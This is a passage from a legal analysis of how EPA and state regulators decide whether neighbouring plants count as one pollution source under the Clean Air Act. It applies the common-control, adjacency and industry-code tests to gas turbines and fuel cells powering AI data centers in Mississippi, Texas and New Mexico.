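Another state could reach the opposite result on similar facts. The New York order concerned a landfill and a separately owned gas-to-energy plant that also shared tax credits. New York's regulator had found no common control, and EPA let the permit stand. EPA explained that states did not have to adopt its presumption, although they could not reasonably ignore the shared site.

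Under this approach, EPA could have found either that Meadowbrook and Keystone were under common control or that they were not. Keystone would normally rely on Meadowbrook to deal with gas that Keystone had a legal duty to control, and Keystone's supply would affect how much Meadowbrook produced and emitted. But Keystone could burn the gas itself, Meadowbrook could buy elsewhere, and the two shared no staff, managers or equipment. EPA acknowledged that its earlier letters could support both answers and gave this as a reason to change the test.

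### The power to dictate

William Wehrum, who had written the 2007 memo on oil and gas sites and was again in charge of EPA's air office, signed the reply. He defined control as "the power or authority of one entity to dictate decisions of the other". Those decisions must be ones that could affect whether air pollution rules apply or whether a company complies with them. Merely being able to influence those decisions is not enough.

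Wehrum wrote that one company can dictate to another by giving an order that the other must follow or by leaving it only one possible response. The power to do so may come from ownership, a chain of command, a contract or some less formal arrangement. Influence becomes control when the other company can no longer choose whether or how to do something. He observed that customers, suppliers and markets constrain nearly every business, and he did not think a bargain between independent companies put one in control of the other.

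The relevant decisions include whether to build or alter polluting equipment, how to run it, and whether to install pollution controls. Decisions about monitoring, testing, recordkeeping and reporting also count. Power over matters unrelated to air permits does not, so a company does not control its neighbor merely by providing security guards for both sites.

Wehrum presented the test as largely a return to the SEC's "power to direct", but the history only partly supports him. EPA adopted the SEC definition in a 1980 notice, but the same notice described control as involving one business's power to "affect" another's construction or pollution control decisions, which sounds closer to influence than to direction. The SEC definition also concerns the management of a whole company, while Wehrum's test covers only decisions that bear on air rules.

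One of Wehrum's examples shows how much influence the new test permits. Company A must accept and process everything company B produces. When B produces more, A has to process more and may emit more. Wehrum concluded that B still does not control A, provided that A decides for itself how to run its polluting and pollution-control equipment and whether to expand. EPA had counted this kind of contract as evidence of control in Ocean County.

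The example is easier to defend because air permitting is based on potential to emit. B can make A's plant run harder, but A's potential emissions depend on its equipment and enforceable limits, so B cannot make A a major source unless A expands or gives up a limit. However, if A's permit includes a cap and B produces more than A may lawfully process, A has to violate either the permit or the contract, and B's decision directly affects A's compliance. Wehrum did not address this possibility.

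Wehrum found Meadowbrook itself an easy case. Meadowbrook could force Keystone to use its flares by refusing gas, and Wehrum conceded that this was arguably a form of control. But Keystone could still comply with the landfill standards by running its own flares, over which Meadowbrook had no power. Keystone could affect how much gas Meadowbrook received but could not tell it how to process the gas or control the emissions.

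The flares make this an easy case. A landfill with no flares and no other buyer would depend on its neighbor to comply with the law, and the argument for control would be much stronger. Wehrum also conditioned his conclusion on Keystone's permit not changing in a way that let Meadowbrook determine whether Keystone complied. He left the final decision to Pennsylvania because states with approved programs keep discretion over control, as they do over adjacency.

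### Why EPA narrowed the test

Besides the inconsistent results, Wehrum was concerned about making companies responsible for each other's compliance. Under Title V, a senior officer, called the "responsible official," must certify that permit applications are accurate and complete and that the source complies with its permit. If the two sites were one source under Keystone's permit, Keystone's officer would have to certify Meadowbrook's compliance. Meadowbrook pointed out that Keystone had no access to its proprietary equipment, and that a false certification could lead to criminal liability.

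New Source Review raises a similar problem because, before changing a major source, a company must calculate the net change in emissions, including other increases and decreases across the source over about five years. Wehrum doubted that a company could do this for equipment that someone else controls. He also thought it unfair that a company could be liable for a neighbor's violation it had no power to prevent. In Ocean County, EPA had told the companies that it could take enforcement action against whichever one it found responsible.

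The certification problem seems the easiest to solve, because officials can give each company its own permit and still count their emissions together. Virginia did this for three chemical companies on one site. Separate permits do less to solve the New Source Review problem, since a company planning a new boiler would still need its neighbor's emissions figures. The liability objection is serious if counting emissions together makes each company responsible for the other. It is weaker where a rule only requires each company to report its own capacity and the government adds up the figures.

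Wehrum's narrower reading can also work against companies. He wanted to stop companies that have no power over each other's permits from claiming to be one source in order to share credit for reductions under the bubble.

### Ameresco and the shared activity

Wisconsin's regulator soon found a case where the new test seemed to require aggregation. Ameresco, an energy company, ran a generating station on a landfill's property in Janesville. The landfill collected the gas, and Ameresco filtered, dried and compressed it before burning it in three engines. The landfill was about to expand, which would bring it under a newer federal standard. Under that standard, a landfill owner that chooses to treat its gas must monitor the treatment and keep records. But Ameresco ran the treatment equipment, so the landfill would depend on Ameresco for its own compliance.

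Wisconsin reasoned that Ameresco could dictate whether the landfill complied, and proposed to treat the two as one source. This was a natural reading of Meadowbrook, because Wehrum had written that EPA would generally find common control where a company could not make independent decisions affecting its compliance.

In a reply to Wisconsin that October, EPA (2018) accepted that Ameresco could be said to control the treatment equipment but disagreed that this made everything on the site one source. Anna Marie Wood, who directed its air quality policy division, distinguished control over an activity from control over a company. The regulation covers activities "under the control of the same person (or persons under common control)". If two companies are under common control, all of their activities that meet the other two conditions belong to one source. Control over a single activity does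 not show that the companies are under common control.

Wood gave the example of two independent manufacturers that share a wastewater treatment plant for convenience. She thought treating their factories as one source would stretch the regulation. In her view, companies are normally under common control when a central authority, such as a parent company, directs them. Officials might also find common control where one company controls a "substantial portion" (she did not say how much) of another's relevant operations, but not where the overlap is small.

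Both companies had some control over the treatment equipment, but Wood advised Wisconsin to assign it to only one source. If officials counted it in both, the same emissions could push two sources over a threshold, or the same reduction could keep two sources below it. The equipment might also then have to meet conflicting requirements. The federal standard made the landfill's owner responsible for gas treatment, so Wisconsin could assign the equipment to the landfill and treat Ameresco's engines as a separate source.

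Wood's letter made the Meadowbrook test harder to satisfy less than six months after EPA announced it. Under her reading, a company can have the power to decide whether its neighbor complies with a particular rule without the two being under common control.

### Eastman and the older findings

In December 2018 the owner of the Ocean County Landfill asked EPA to reverse the 2009 finding. The owner had already challenged it in court, but in 2011 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, held that it could not yet review the finding because EPA's letter was not a final action, according to Midpage's summary of *Ocean County Landfill Corp. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2011). EPA then drafted a single federal operating permit for the landfill and the power company, according to its notice *Ocean County Landfill and MRPC Holdings LFGTE Operations*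 (2015). In January 2016 two waste industry associations objected that the draft departed from practical permitting policy, according to SCS Engineers' *The NWRA and SWANA React to EPA Region 2 Common Control Issue* (2016).

EPA (2019) answered the landfill's request in a letter to New Jersey's regulator that July. It thought a change in policy was not usually a good enough reason for a state to revisit an old determination, especially when the facts had not changed.

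The Eastman Chemical Company received the same answer. Eastman, Arkema and Solenis had chemical operations in the same industrial grouping on contiguous properties in Courtland, Virginia. EPA found "an element of common control" among the three in 2004 and confirmed its view in 2009 after some of the facts changed, so Virginia treated them as a single source, with the separate permits mentioned above. In August 2019 Eastman argued that the three did not meet the Meadowbrook test for common control and asked EPA to reverse its finding.

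EPA (2020) declined to apply the new test because Eastman had not presented any changed facts and Virginia had not asked for help. EPA added that the earlier letters had never bound Virginia, and that the new ones did not require it to reconsider its decision. More generally, the agency feared that reopening old determinations would upset settled expectations and strain permitting authorities' resources.

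Eastman's case therefore leaves open how the 2018 test would apply to three chemical companies on one site, but it shows that two groups of plants with the same contracts can have different legal status because officials reviewed one group before April 2018 and the other afterward. EPA said that new facts might justify another review. A company in Eastman's position could presumably renegotiate its contracts and ask again, although the agency did not discuss that step. EPA's index of source determinations, last updated in March 2026, lists no later letter on control.

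### Contracts that divide one operation

The main objection to the 2018 test is that a contract can now keep plants that work as one from being counted as a single source. Two companies can build plants side by side, connect their equipment and depend on each other for fuel or customers, yet the plants remain separate sources if each company makes its own decisions about air pollution.

Williams Mullen's *Time to Make a Change* (2018) told clients that the new reading might let manufacturers do business with neighbors they had avoided for fear of aggregation. Jackson Walker advised data center developers that ownership structure, along with siting and emission limits, can determine whether a project gets a minor source permit or faces a review lasting several years.

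Wehrum wrote that companies should not use EPA's new approach to "artificially separate a source into multiple sources" and evade the rules, and Wood told Wisconsin to guard against circumvention. Neither explained how to recognize an artificial separation. Wood also noted that a landfill owner cannot contract away a duty that a federal standard places on it. This limit protects the duty, but in the Wisconsin case it also gave EPA a reason to count the two companies' emissions separately.

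Wehrum answered that dependence belongs under the industry code condition instead. If one installation mainly serves another, officials can class it as a support facility and give it the other's industry code. This is consistent with EPA's 1980 decision, but it does not resolve the objection, because all three conditions must hold and a shared industry code does not put two independent companies under common control.

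The test itself offers better protection against sham arrangements. A developer gains nothing by putting its power plant in a subsidiary, because the parent company can dictate to both. Hiring a nominally independent operator does not help either if the operator has to follow the developer's orders. But two independent companies can still plan a joint operation, divide the decisions between them and be treated as separate sources. EPA does not regard this as evasion, because each company answers for what it controls. Someone who thinks the threshold should reflect the size of the whole operation will disagree.

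When an independent power company next door supplies a data center, whether the two are under common control depends largely on their contract. If the power company must supply whatever electricity the data center needs, but decides for itself which turbines to run and how to control their emissions, Wehrum's reasoning suggests that they are separate sources. If the data center's owner can order particular turbines on and off or veto new pollution controls, the owner controls decisions that Wehrum considered relevant, and the case for common control is much stronger. An owner who wants the smaller permit has a reason to give up those rights, but that may be hard if the data center has no other power supply.

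## xAI's Southaven turbines and the same-industry condition

Gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, supply electricity to Colossus 2, a data center across the state line in Memphis. The AI company xAI uses Colossus 2 to run its chatbot, Grok, and an xAI subsidiary owns the turbines, so common control is easy to show, unlike in the Meadowbrook case. The same-industry condition is harder to show because generating electricity and processing data are different industries.

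### The turbines and the disputes over them

The subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought the Southaven property in July 2025. The property is about a mile from Colossus 2, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI*. SpaceX acquired xAI in early 2026 and now calls it SpaceXAI.

The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), filed in federal court that April, gives the most detailed account of the plant. It alleges that xAI and MZX Tech installed 27 turbines between August and December 2025 and ran them without an air permit. Together, the turbines could generate at least 495 megawatts. The NAACP estimated that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the 250-ton PSD threshold, along with 580 tons of carbon monoxide, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde. The thirteen larger turbines relied on water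 injection to limit nitrogen oxides, while the other fourteen had catalytic equipment to remove them.

Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that it needed no permit because the turbines would stay on trailers and were therefore "mobile" and "temporary". By October 2026 there were 69 of them, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The state normally lets such turbines run for up to twelve months, but it gave some of xAI's turbines five more months because the permanent plant was late. By then, the NAACP's estimate of nitrogen oxide emissions had risen to more than 5,000 tons a year.

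The permanent plant will have 41 turbines and a capacity of about 1,200 megawatts. Mississippi issued its permit in March 2026, and xAI has said it will remove the 69 temporary turbines by July 2027, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*. Ireland (2026) reported in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* that the state's Permit Board upheld the permit in November after a two-day hearing.

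The NAACP (2026) had objected to the draft of that permit because the state left the 27 turbines already on the site out of its emissions estimates. The turbines clearly met the three conditions for aggregation, because one company owned them all, kept them on one property and used them to generate electricity. The state could leave the 27 out only because it did not treat them as stationary sources. An aggregation rule adds up only the emissions the law counts, so an exemption can lower the total even when nobody has split a project into smaller parts.

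The lawsuit centers on the same exemption. The Justice Department joined the case in June and asked the court to dismiss it, partly on national security grounds. Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19. On October 30 she also denied xAI's motion to dismiss and held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air plan, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. She had not yet decided whether to order the turbines shut down while the case continues.

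Mississippi's regulator responded that it is not a party to the case and that the order does not bind it, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. Setty (2026) reported in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* that by the end of November the federal government had asked the court for permission to appeal the refusal to dismiss.

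These disputes do not depend on whether the power plant and Colossus 2 are one source. The NAACP treated the plant as a source by itself, which was enough because the emissions it alleged were far above the threshold. No regulator or party appears to have applied the three-part test to the plant and the data center together, so applying it here is only an illustration.

### Industry codes and support facilities

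The Standard Industrial Classification puts electricity generation in major group 49, with gas and sanitary services, and data processing in major group 73, business services. An official who compared only these two numbers would find that the turbines and Colossus 2 fail the same-industry condition and are separate sources, no matter how close together they are or who owns them.

EPA chose the codes in 1980 as an easier substitute for asking whether activities work together. But the codes sort businesses by what they produce, and a supplier usually produces something different from its customer. A power plant built to run one data center therefore has a different code from that data center, even though two unrelated data centers share a code.

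EPA set out the support facility principle in the preamble to the 1980 rule. Officials classify a source by its primary activity, meaning its main product or service. Installations that convey, store or otherwise help to produce that product take the same classification, even when they include "units with a different two-digit SIC code". If an installation supports two separate activities, officials group it with the one that relies on it more.

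A power plant can meet the same-industry condition if its turbines supply only a data center. Officials can then class the turbines in major group 73 along with the computers, because the data center needs electricity to produce the computing it sells or uses. SpaceX listed a code of this kind, for data processing, when it applied to install 35 gas turbines near the Port of Brownsville in Texas, according to The 956 Report's *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026).

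The principle requires officials to find out who uses the electricity, which brings back some of the inquiry into function that EPA had wanted to avoid. That is easy if the plant has one customer and no connection to the grid. If it also sells power to the public, officials have to judge which activity it mainly serves. A plant that sends most of its output to the grid is in the electricity business, so it would probably stay in major group 49 even if the same company owned a data center next door. A developer could therefore try to have the plant and the data center treated as separate sources by finding other buyers for the power.

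Still, function matters less here than it did in EPA's old letters on adjacency. Under the support facility principle, an installation's function can change its industry code, but the installation must still be near the data center and under common control with it. An installation forty miles away cannot meet the nearness condition by having a pipeline or power line to the data center.

### The three conditions at Southaven

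Common control is the clearest of the three conditions. xAI owns all of MZX Tech and can dictate its decisions about air pollution, which is enough under the Meadowbrook test. The NAACP also pointed out that Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, is authorized to sign MZX Tech's air permit documents.

The same-industry condition is probably met too. It fails on industry codes alone, but the company built the plant to power Colossus 2, which makes the turbines a natural example of a support facility. This could change if xAI later sold much of the electricity to someone else.

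Adjacency is the doubtful condition, because two sites a mile apart, one supplying the other with electricity, could count as adjacent under the General Motors memo but probably not under EPA's 2019 interpretation.

The state line complicates this further because it puts the two sites in different federal circuits, although none of the three conditions refers to state boundaries. Tennessee is in the Sixth Circuit, where the *Summit* court held that a functional relationship does not make distant sites adjacent. Mississippi is in the Fifth, where a state with an approved program has more freedom to consider how the sites work together. Regulators in the two states could therefore reach different answers about the same two sites.

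Those answers would matter mainly for the data center's own generators. Suppose Colossus 2 has twenty backup generators that could emit 150 tons of nitrogen oxides a year (a hypothetical figure). They are on the data center's property and are there to keep its computers running, so if xAI controls them, they belong to the same source as the data center. If that source is separate from the power plant, it is a minor source under PSD. If the plant and the data center are one source, the turbines already make it major, and the generators' 150 tons would far exceed the 40-ton trigger for another review. xAI would then have to install the best available controls on the generators, unless reductions elsewhere in the source canceled out the increase.

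The power plant would need a PSD permit whether or not regulators combined it with the data center, because by the NAACP's estimate it is already well over the threshold. The generators are in Tennessee, where regulators have the weaker legal basis for counting a site a mile away as adjacent, so in practice the generators would probably stay separate from the plant.

xAI is planning another data center, which the NAACP calls Colossus 3, immediately south of Colossus 2. This appears to be the $20 billion project, named MACROHARDRR, that MZX Tech has begun building on its Southaven land. If the turbines also supply that building, the case for treating it as part of the same source as the power plant is stronger than the case for Colossus 2. It is closer to the plant and in the same state, and MZX Tech holds both sites.

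The new data center could also link the other two sites. An official might find that the power plant is adjacent to Colossus 3 and that Colossus 3 is adjacent to Colossus 2, and conclude that all three are one source. In 2016, EPA ruled out such daisy chains for oil and gas by measuring every distance from the shared equipment, but it has no such rule for data centers. A similar rule that measured a quarter mile from the turbines would leave Colossus 2 outside the source, however many buildings xAI put in between.

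The industry code would not matter for hazardous air pollutants. By the NAACP's figure of 19 tons of formaldehyde, the plant alone exceeds the 10-ton threshold for a single toxic substance. Officials would add the data center's toxic emissions only if the two sites lay within one contiguous area, and they probably do not, because a mile of land owned by others separates them.

### When another company owns the power plant

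If xAI sold the turbines to an unrelated power company, the plant would still supply the same computers from the same place, so it could remain a support facility in major group 73. But the plant and the data center would no longer meet the control condition unless the sale contract let xAI dictate air pollution decisions. Without that control, they would be two sources even if they stood side by side.

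At Southaven the sale would achieve little, since the new owner would still need a major-source permit for the turbines. The gain is larger when each part is below the threshold alone. Take a power plant that could emit 200 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and, next door, a data center whose generators could emit 150. Changing one fact at a time gives these results under PSD:

| Arrangement | Condition that fails | Likely result |
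|---|---|---|
| One company owns both, and the plant supplies only the data center | None | One major source of 350 tons |
| One company owns both, but the plant sells most of its power to the grid | Industrial grouping | Two minor sources |
| One company owns both, but the plant is a mile away | Adjacency, under the 2019 reading | Two minor sources |
| An unrelated company owns the plant and makes its own decisions about air pollution | Common control | Two minor sources |
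| An unrelated company owns the plant but must follow the data center owner's orders on running the turbines and controlling pollution | None | One major source of 350 tons |

At least one developer already plans to build a power plant for a data center with an unrelated owner. In July 2026 EPA issued a memo on "islanded" power plants, which have no connection to the electricity grid. Its example was a planned plant of about 500 megawatts, with gas turbines and engines, that would power only an adjacent data center owned by someone else.

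The memo concerns only the Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990 to reduce sulfur dioxide from power plants. EPA concluded that the program does not cover plants with no grid connection. It relied on definitions in its own regulations and in a 1990 Energy Department reporting form, which describes an electric utility as an organization that provides electricity primarily for public use.

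Earthjustice and a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council objected in a September letter, *Acid Rain Program and “Islanded” Power Generation Facilities* (2026), that EPA had borrowed the wrong definition. The acid rain rules take the meaning of "generator" from the Energy Department form, but their own definition of a utility covers anyone who sells electricity. On that reading, a company that sells power to one data center is a utility even if the public never receives any.

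In a footnote, Earthjustice also argued that, under New Source Review, the "adjacent" plants in the memo would meet EPA's own test for a support facility, and it quoted the agency's 1980 statement about different industry codes. This is a good argument on the industry condition, because a plant that exclusively powers the data center next door plainly assists it, and having no grid connection makes other customers less likely.

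But EPA's example involves two owners, so the control condition would probably not be met. The word "adjacent" in a memo about acid rain is also not a source determination under New Source Review. Earthjustice's footnote therefore does not show that the plant and the data center are one source, and EPA's memo does not show that they are separate sources.

On EPA's reading, the plant is not subject to the Acid Rain Program because, without a grid connection, it does not serve the public. But the lack of a connection also strengthens the case for putting the plant in the data center's industrial grouping under New Source Review, which makes aggregation more likely if one developer owns both. Hiring an unrelated power company would remove much of the aggregation risk.

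### SpaceX's turbines and fuel cells in Texas

SpaceX's plans in Texas have raised the aggregation question more directly than Southaven has. The company wants to install two sets of generating equipment on one tract at Boca Chica. The first set is the 35 gas turbines with the data-processing industry code, which have a combined capacity of about 748 megawatts. On November 16, 2026, Texas approved a permit that caps their nitrogen oxide emissions at 248.86 tons a year, 1.14 tons below the PSD threshold.

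Three days earlier, SpaceX had applied for a permit for more than 13,000 fuel cells to power a data center called Starmind, according to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX为Starmind数据中心申请燃料电池供电，排放许可面临合并审批争议* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on TechCrunch and the state filings. The fuel cells would have a combined capacity of 4.3 gigawatts and could emit 245 tons of carbon monoxide and 57 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. TechCrunch reported that eight of the turbines would remain to power a different data center and could emit 244 tons of nitrogen oxides, although SpaceX's filing describes eight larger replacements. On TechCrunch's figures, the eight turbines and the fuel cells together could emit 301 tons of nitrogen oxides.

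The two installations seem to meet all three conditions for a single source. SpaceX controls both, they are on the same tract, and they belong to the same industry. Although they supply different data centers, both data centers are in major group 73.

SpaceX argues that the two projects are economically independent and need no combined review. Economic independence bears on whether the turbines and fuel cells are one project, under the separate doctrine for substantially related changes. 凤凰网科技 presents SpaceX's argument as a competing position to the three-part test, but that test determines whether the turbines and fuel cells are one source.

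SpaceX could lose on the first question and still avoid PSD review. If the turbines are a minor source and the fuel cells are a separate, later project below 250 tons, neither triggers review when SpaceX builds it, even though together they form a major source. This is harder to argue because SpaceX applied for the fuel cells before Texas had approved the turbines. But projects can overlap in time without depending on each other, and SpaceX can note that the turbines and fuel cells would supply separate data centers. The Texas regulator has not decided.

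## Project Jupiter and two gas plants just under the limit

Project Jupiter is a campus of four data centers under construction near Santa Teresa, in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Oracle is the tenant, and the campus will supply computing capacity to OpenAI. In November 2025 Acoma LLC, an affiliate of the developer BorderPlex Digital Assets, applied for air permits for two gas-fired power plants, the East and West Microgrids, which would power the campus without the public grid. Acoma proposed to cap nitrogen oxide emissions at 248.90 tons a year at the East plant and 249.97 at the West plant, just below the 250-ton PSD threshold.

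### The sum for one source and for two

The applications described 41 turbines with a combined capacity of about 2.8 gigawatts, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Project Jupiter permit applications forecast massive carbon fuel use*. (State notices two months later listed 63 turbines, perhaps because they included alternative models.)

To stay out of PSD, Acoma needed the state to treat the two plants as separate sources and also needed a cap on each one, because either plant could exceed 250 tons a year by itself without a cap. The East plant could emit up to 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to the New Mexico Environment Department's *Incomplete Determination of Air Quality Permit Application No. 10732* (2025). The West plant could emit up to 388 tons, according to the department's *Incomplete Determination of Air Quality Permit Application No. 10734* (2025).

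| Nitrogen oxides, tons a year | East plant | West plant | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential emissions without caps | Up to 521 | Up to 388 | Up to 909 |
| Caps in the November 2025 applications | 248.90 | 249.97 | 498.87 |
| Estimates in the state's January 2026 notices | 245.0 | 245.0 | 490.0 |

Each plant would be minor under PSD if counted separately. Their combined emissions would be almost twice the 250-ton threshold, so if they counted as one source, Acoma could have avoided PSD only by bringing the total below that limit. Treating the plants separately nearly doubled the nitrogen oxides that the campus's power supply could emit without PSD review.

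That review would have let the state decide what counted as the best available pollution controls. Acoma already planned catalytic equipment for nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide, so the hardware might not have changed much, but the emission limits could have been stricter. PSD review would also have taken longer, since New Mexico allows 180 days to decide on a PSD permit once the application is complete, compared with 90 days for a minor source permit.

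Colin Cox, a lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity, said the developers had split the project to avoid monitoring its effects on air quality, according to KANW's *Data center Project Jupiter’s greenhouse gas emissions could rival NM’s largest cities*. This is partly right, because PSD can require measuring the surrounding air for up to a year before construction, which a minor source usually avoids. But Acoma still had to model whether its emissions would violate air standards, and its turbines would have had continuous monitors for nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide. Each plant would also have needed a Title V permit, because 245 tons is well over that program's 100-ton threshold.

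### The land between the plants

The two plants easily met two of the three conditions for a single source. Both would generate electricity, so they belonged to the same industrial grouping. The applications named Acoma as the operator of both and Doña Ana County as the owner, according to El Chuqueño's *The Santa Teresa Data Center*. The county holds title to the property under the bonds that financed the project. The plants were therefore under common control whether officials looked to the operator or the owner, and only adjacency was in doubt.

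Cox argued that a small piece of land between two power plants does not matter when one owner uses both to supply the same project, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *Blurred Lines* (2025). Maleena Light, in a public comment, likewise called the project a single source that Acoma had improperly divided between two permits.

BorderPlex told the Albuquerque Journal that it chose the design for engineering reasons. It said that the data center buildings had to stand very close together to work as large AI clusters, and that it put the power plants at two locations about 1.25 miles apart because of the shape of the remaining land.

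The state Environment Department's air quality bureau indicated, in correspondence Acoma attached to its applications, that the plants were not "a single stationary source" because they would be on noncontiguous parcels, the Albuquerque Journal reported. The bureau acknowledged that both plants would supply the same campus.

If that was the bureau's whole reason, it was incomplete. The rule covers properties that are "contiguous or adjacent", so a gap between two parcels shows only that they are not contiguous. The bureau still had to decide whether 1.25 miles was close enough to count as adjacent.

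It could well have reached the same answer. Under EPA's 2019 reading, which is based only on proximity, sites more than a mile apart are probably separate. The opponents' argument depends on function, as EPA's did in the General Motors memo, and New Mexico, like Mississippi, may consider function. Their case is still weaker than the one about General Motors, because the Lansing plants exchanged parts of the same cars, while two power plants can supply one customer without depending on each other.

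EPA's 2019 memo allows properties to count as adjacent when a right of way separates them, so Cox's description would fit two plants on either side of a road better than it fits plants 1.25 miles apart.

### The state's objection to the caps

On December 17, 2025, the department ruled both applications incomplete. It asked for evidence for the formaldehyde estimates and told Acoma to recalculate turbine emissions without a reduction of up to 10 percent for how the turbines would be dispatched. It also told Acoma either to propose a lower cap for each plant or to apply for a PSD permit.

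The department wrote in both letters that a cap so close to the threshold was "not practically enforceable" and that emissions at the cap would affect the air just as much as emissions of 250 tons. It added that each plant's neighbor would emit about the same amounts into the same air.

That last remark mentions the reason for aggregation but doesn't apply it. The department offered Acoma a lower cap for each plant. This would have been pointless if it thought the two plants were one source, because cutting each cap by five or ten tons would have left the total far above 250 tons.

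Acoma reduced its figure to 245.0 tons for each plant. On January 22, 2026, the department ruled the applications complete and announced a preliminary intent to grant both permits by April 22. It called each plant "a PSD minor source," the East plant in *Air Quality Permit Application No. 10732* (2026) and the West plant in *Air Quality Permit Application No. 10734* (2026).

The extra margin does little to answer the December objections. Emitting 245 tons affects the air almost exactly as much as emitting 248.90. A larger margin helps with enforcement because no measurement is perfect, but a monitor that read 2 percent too low would show 245 tons when the plant had emitted 250. The letters and notices do not explain how much margin makes a cap enforceable.

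### From two gas plants to one fuel-cell plant

The department handled the two applications together but continued to treat the plants as separate sources. In a March memo, the head of the air quality bureau asked the state's environment secretary to decide whether to hold a public hearing on both (Hollenberg, 2026, *Solicitud de determinación de audiencia pública*). The secretary approved a hearing after more than 7,000 public comments and moved the deadline for a decision to July 21 (Prokop, 2026, *NM environment officials will hold public hearing on Project Jupiter air permits*).

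On April 27, before any hearing took place, the developers, Oracle and BorderPlex, announced that they would instead build a single microgrid powered by Bloom Energy fuel cells, which produce electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction rather than by burning it. They said the change would reduce water use and protect local air quality. The department did not respond when asked whether its work on the gas plants was now irrelevant, according to Bowling (2026) in *NM Project Jupiter data center developers announce new plans for generating power*.

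Whether the plants were one source or two was therefore never finally decided. The bureau had given its view in correspondence, and the January notices treated the plants as separate. But those notices were preliminary, and the department does not appear to have decided either application.

The new plan needed only one application because it consisted of one plant, under an affiliated company called Yucca Growth Infrastructure. The department's draft *Statement of Basis* (2026), dated July 29, describes fuel cells with a capacity of 2,462 megawatts, not far below that of the 41 turbines. The department expected the whole plant to emit less than 250 tons a year of each pollutant relevant to PSD, even running continuously at full load, so the developers had much less reason to split the project. The plant would still need a Title V permit.

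The draft does not mention the old East and West plants. It does not decide whether the fuel cells, the data center and any future facility nearby might count as one source, leaving that for a possible later review. It also places the plant outside the Sunland Park area, which fails the federal ozone standard. Inside that area, the threshold for nitrogen oxides would be 100 tons at most, and each of the original gas plants would have been a major source whether the state counted them separately or together.

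Opponents also challenged the emissions estimate. Bloom had tested one 65-kilowatt unit and multiplied the result by 37,800, according to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026). Cox argued that this would magnify any small error. His point matters more under a threshold, because if the estimate is too low, a plant classified as a minor source could actually be a major one.

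A dispute separate from aggregation has also slowed the permit. The New Mexico Supreme Court paused the case in August, shortly before a hearing scheduled to start on September 14. New Energy Economy, a clean energy group, had argued that the hearing was premature because the project's gas pipeline still lacked approval (KANW, *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request*, 2026). In September the court rejected the challenge and let the case resume (Bowling, *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*, 2026).

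In October the developers offered an enforceable limit that would hold the plant to 1,600 of its 2,462 megawatts, and said it would reduce emissions by about 35 percent. The limit is also 35 percent below the plant's full capacity, so the reduction seems to come from running the equipment less, not from cleaner equipment. Critics asked why the company would build 862 megawatts that it did not plan to use. The extra capacity may be for backup, since the developers had already told the state that the fuel cells would supply both primary and emergency power.

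The department needed more time to review the changes. On November 3 it joined the developers in asking to cancel a hearing set for December 7, without proposing a new date. Willis reported in *Project Jupiter developer waives air permit deadline* that Yucca also gave up its right to a decision by November 23. Ashraf, citing Bloomberg, reported in *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay* that Yucca gave up that right to avoid a possible denial.

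New Energy Economy asked the state to dismiss the application. Governor-elect Deb Haaland, who takes office in the new year, has said she will pause large data center development on her first day. In mid-November Oracle said the permit was still under review, according to KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats* (2026).

### When a limit is a sham

Keeping the plants below the threshold did not by itself make Acoma's caps improper. Synthetic minor status benefits the public because the owner gives up the right to emit more. If Acoma had kept its promise, the East plant would have emitted less than half its potential.

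The limit has to restrict the plant in practice. In *United States v. Louisiana-Pacific Corp.* (1987), a federal court in Colorado held that limits on operating hours or production could reduce a plant's potential to emit, but a blanket limit on its annual emissions could not. An inspector can check a fuel meter or a log of operating hours much more easily than a year's total emissions. Continuous monitors weaken this objection to blanket limits. Under the January notices, Project Jupiter would have these monitors as well as limits on hours and production.

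Under EPA guidance from June 1989, a permit with precise limits is still a sham if its owner accepts them to start building without major source review and doesn't intend to operate within them. EPA considers such a permit invalid from the start. It tells officials to determine the owner's intent by looking at financing applications, demand forecasts, statements about planned operations, and whether the owner applied for a major source permit at about the same time.

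At Project Jupiter, the demand forecasts would have been worth checking. At the emission rates behind Acoma's figures for potential emissions, the East plant would reach a 245-ton cap in a year at roughly 47 percent of full output, and the West plant at 63 percent. But Stephen Fischmann, a former state utility regulator, estimated that each of the four data centers needed about 700 megawatts, or 2,800 in all, about what the 41 turbines could generate. If he was right, Acoma could eventually have kept to the caps only by running the turbines at much lower emission rates.

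That might have been possible. The applications acknowledged that output under the caps would depend on the pollution rates and fuel efficiency the turbines achieved. In a letter supporting the permits, Oracle (2026) said power use would grow in phases and stay below the application's conservative estimates, but it did not say by how much. The state could therefore have asked for the tenant's power contract, the expected load in each year, and the turbine supplier's guaranteed emission rates, although neither the applications nor the letter shows that the caps were a sham.

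Owners may also later want to emit more. Under the federal rules, if a source becomes major solely because the government relaxes one of its limits, it must go through PSD as though construction had not yet begun. This removes much of the benefit of accepting a strict limit at first and asking for a looser one once the plant is running. In its draft on the fuel cells, the department similarly warned that the plant may need a PSD permit on those terms if the company later adds turbines or engines.

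### When a split is evasion

Rules against sham limits do not determine whether two plants should count as a single source. Even if each of Acoma's caps had been genuine and enforceable, the two plants together would still have been allowed to emit almost twice the threshold for a major source.

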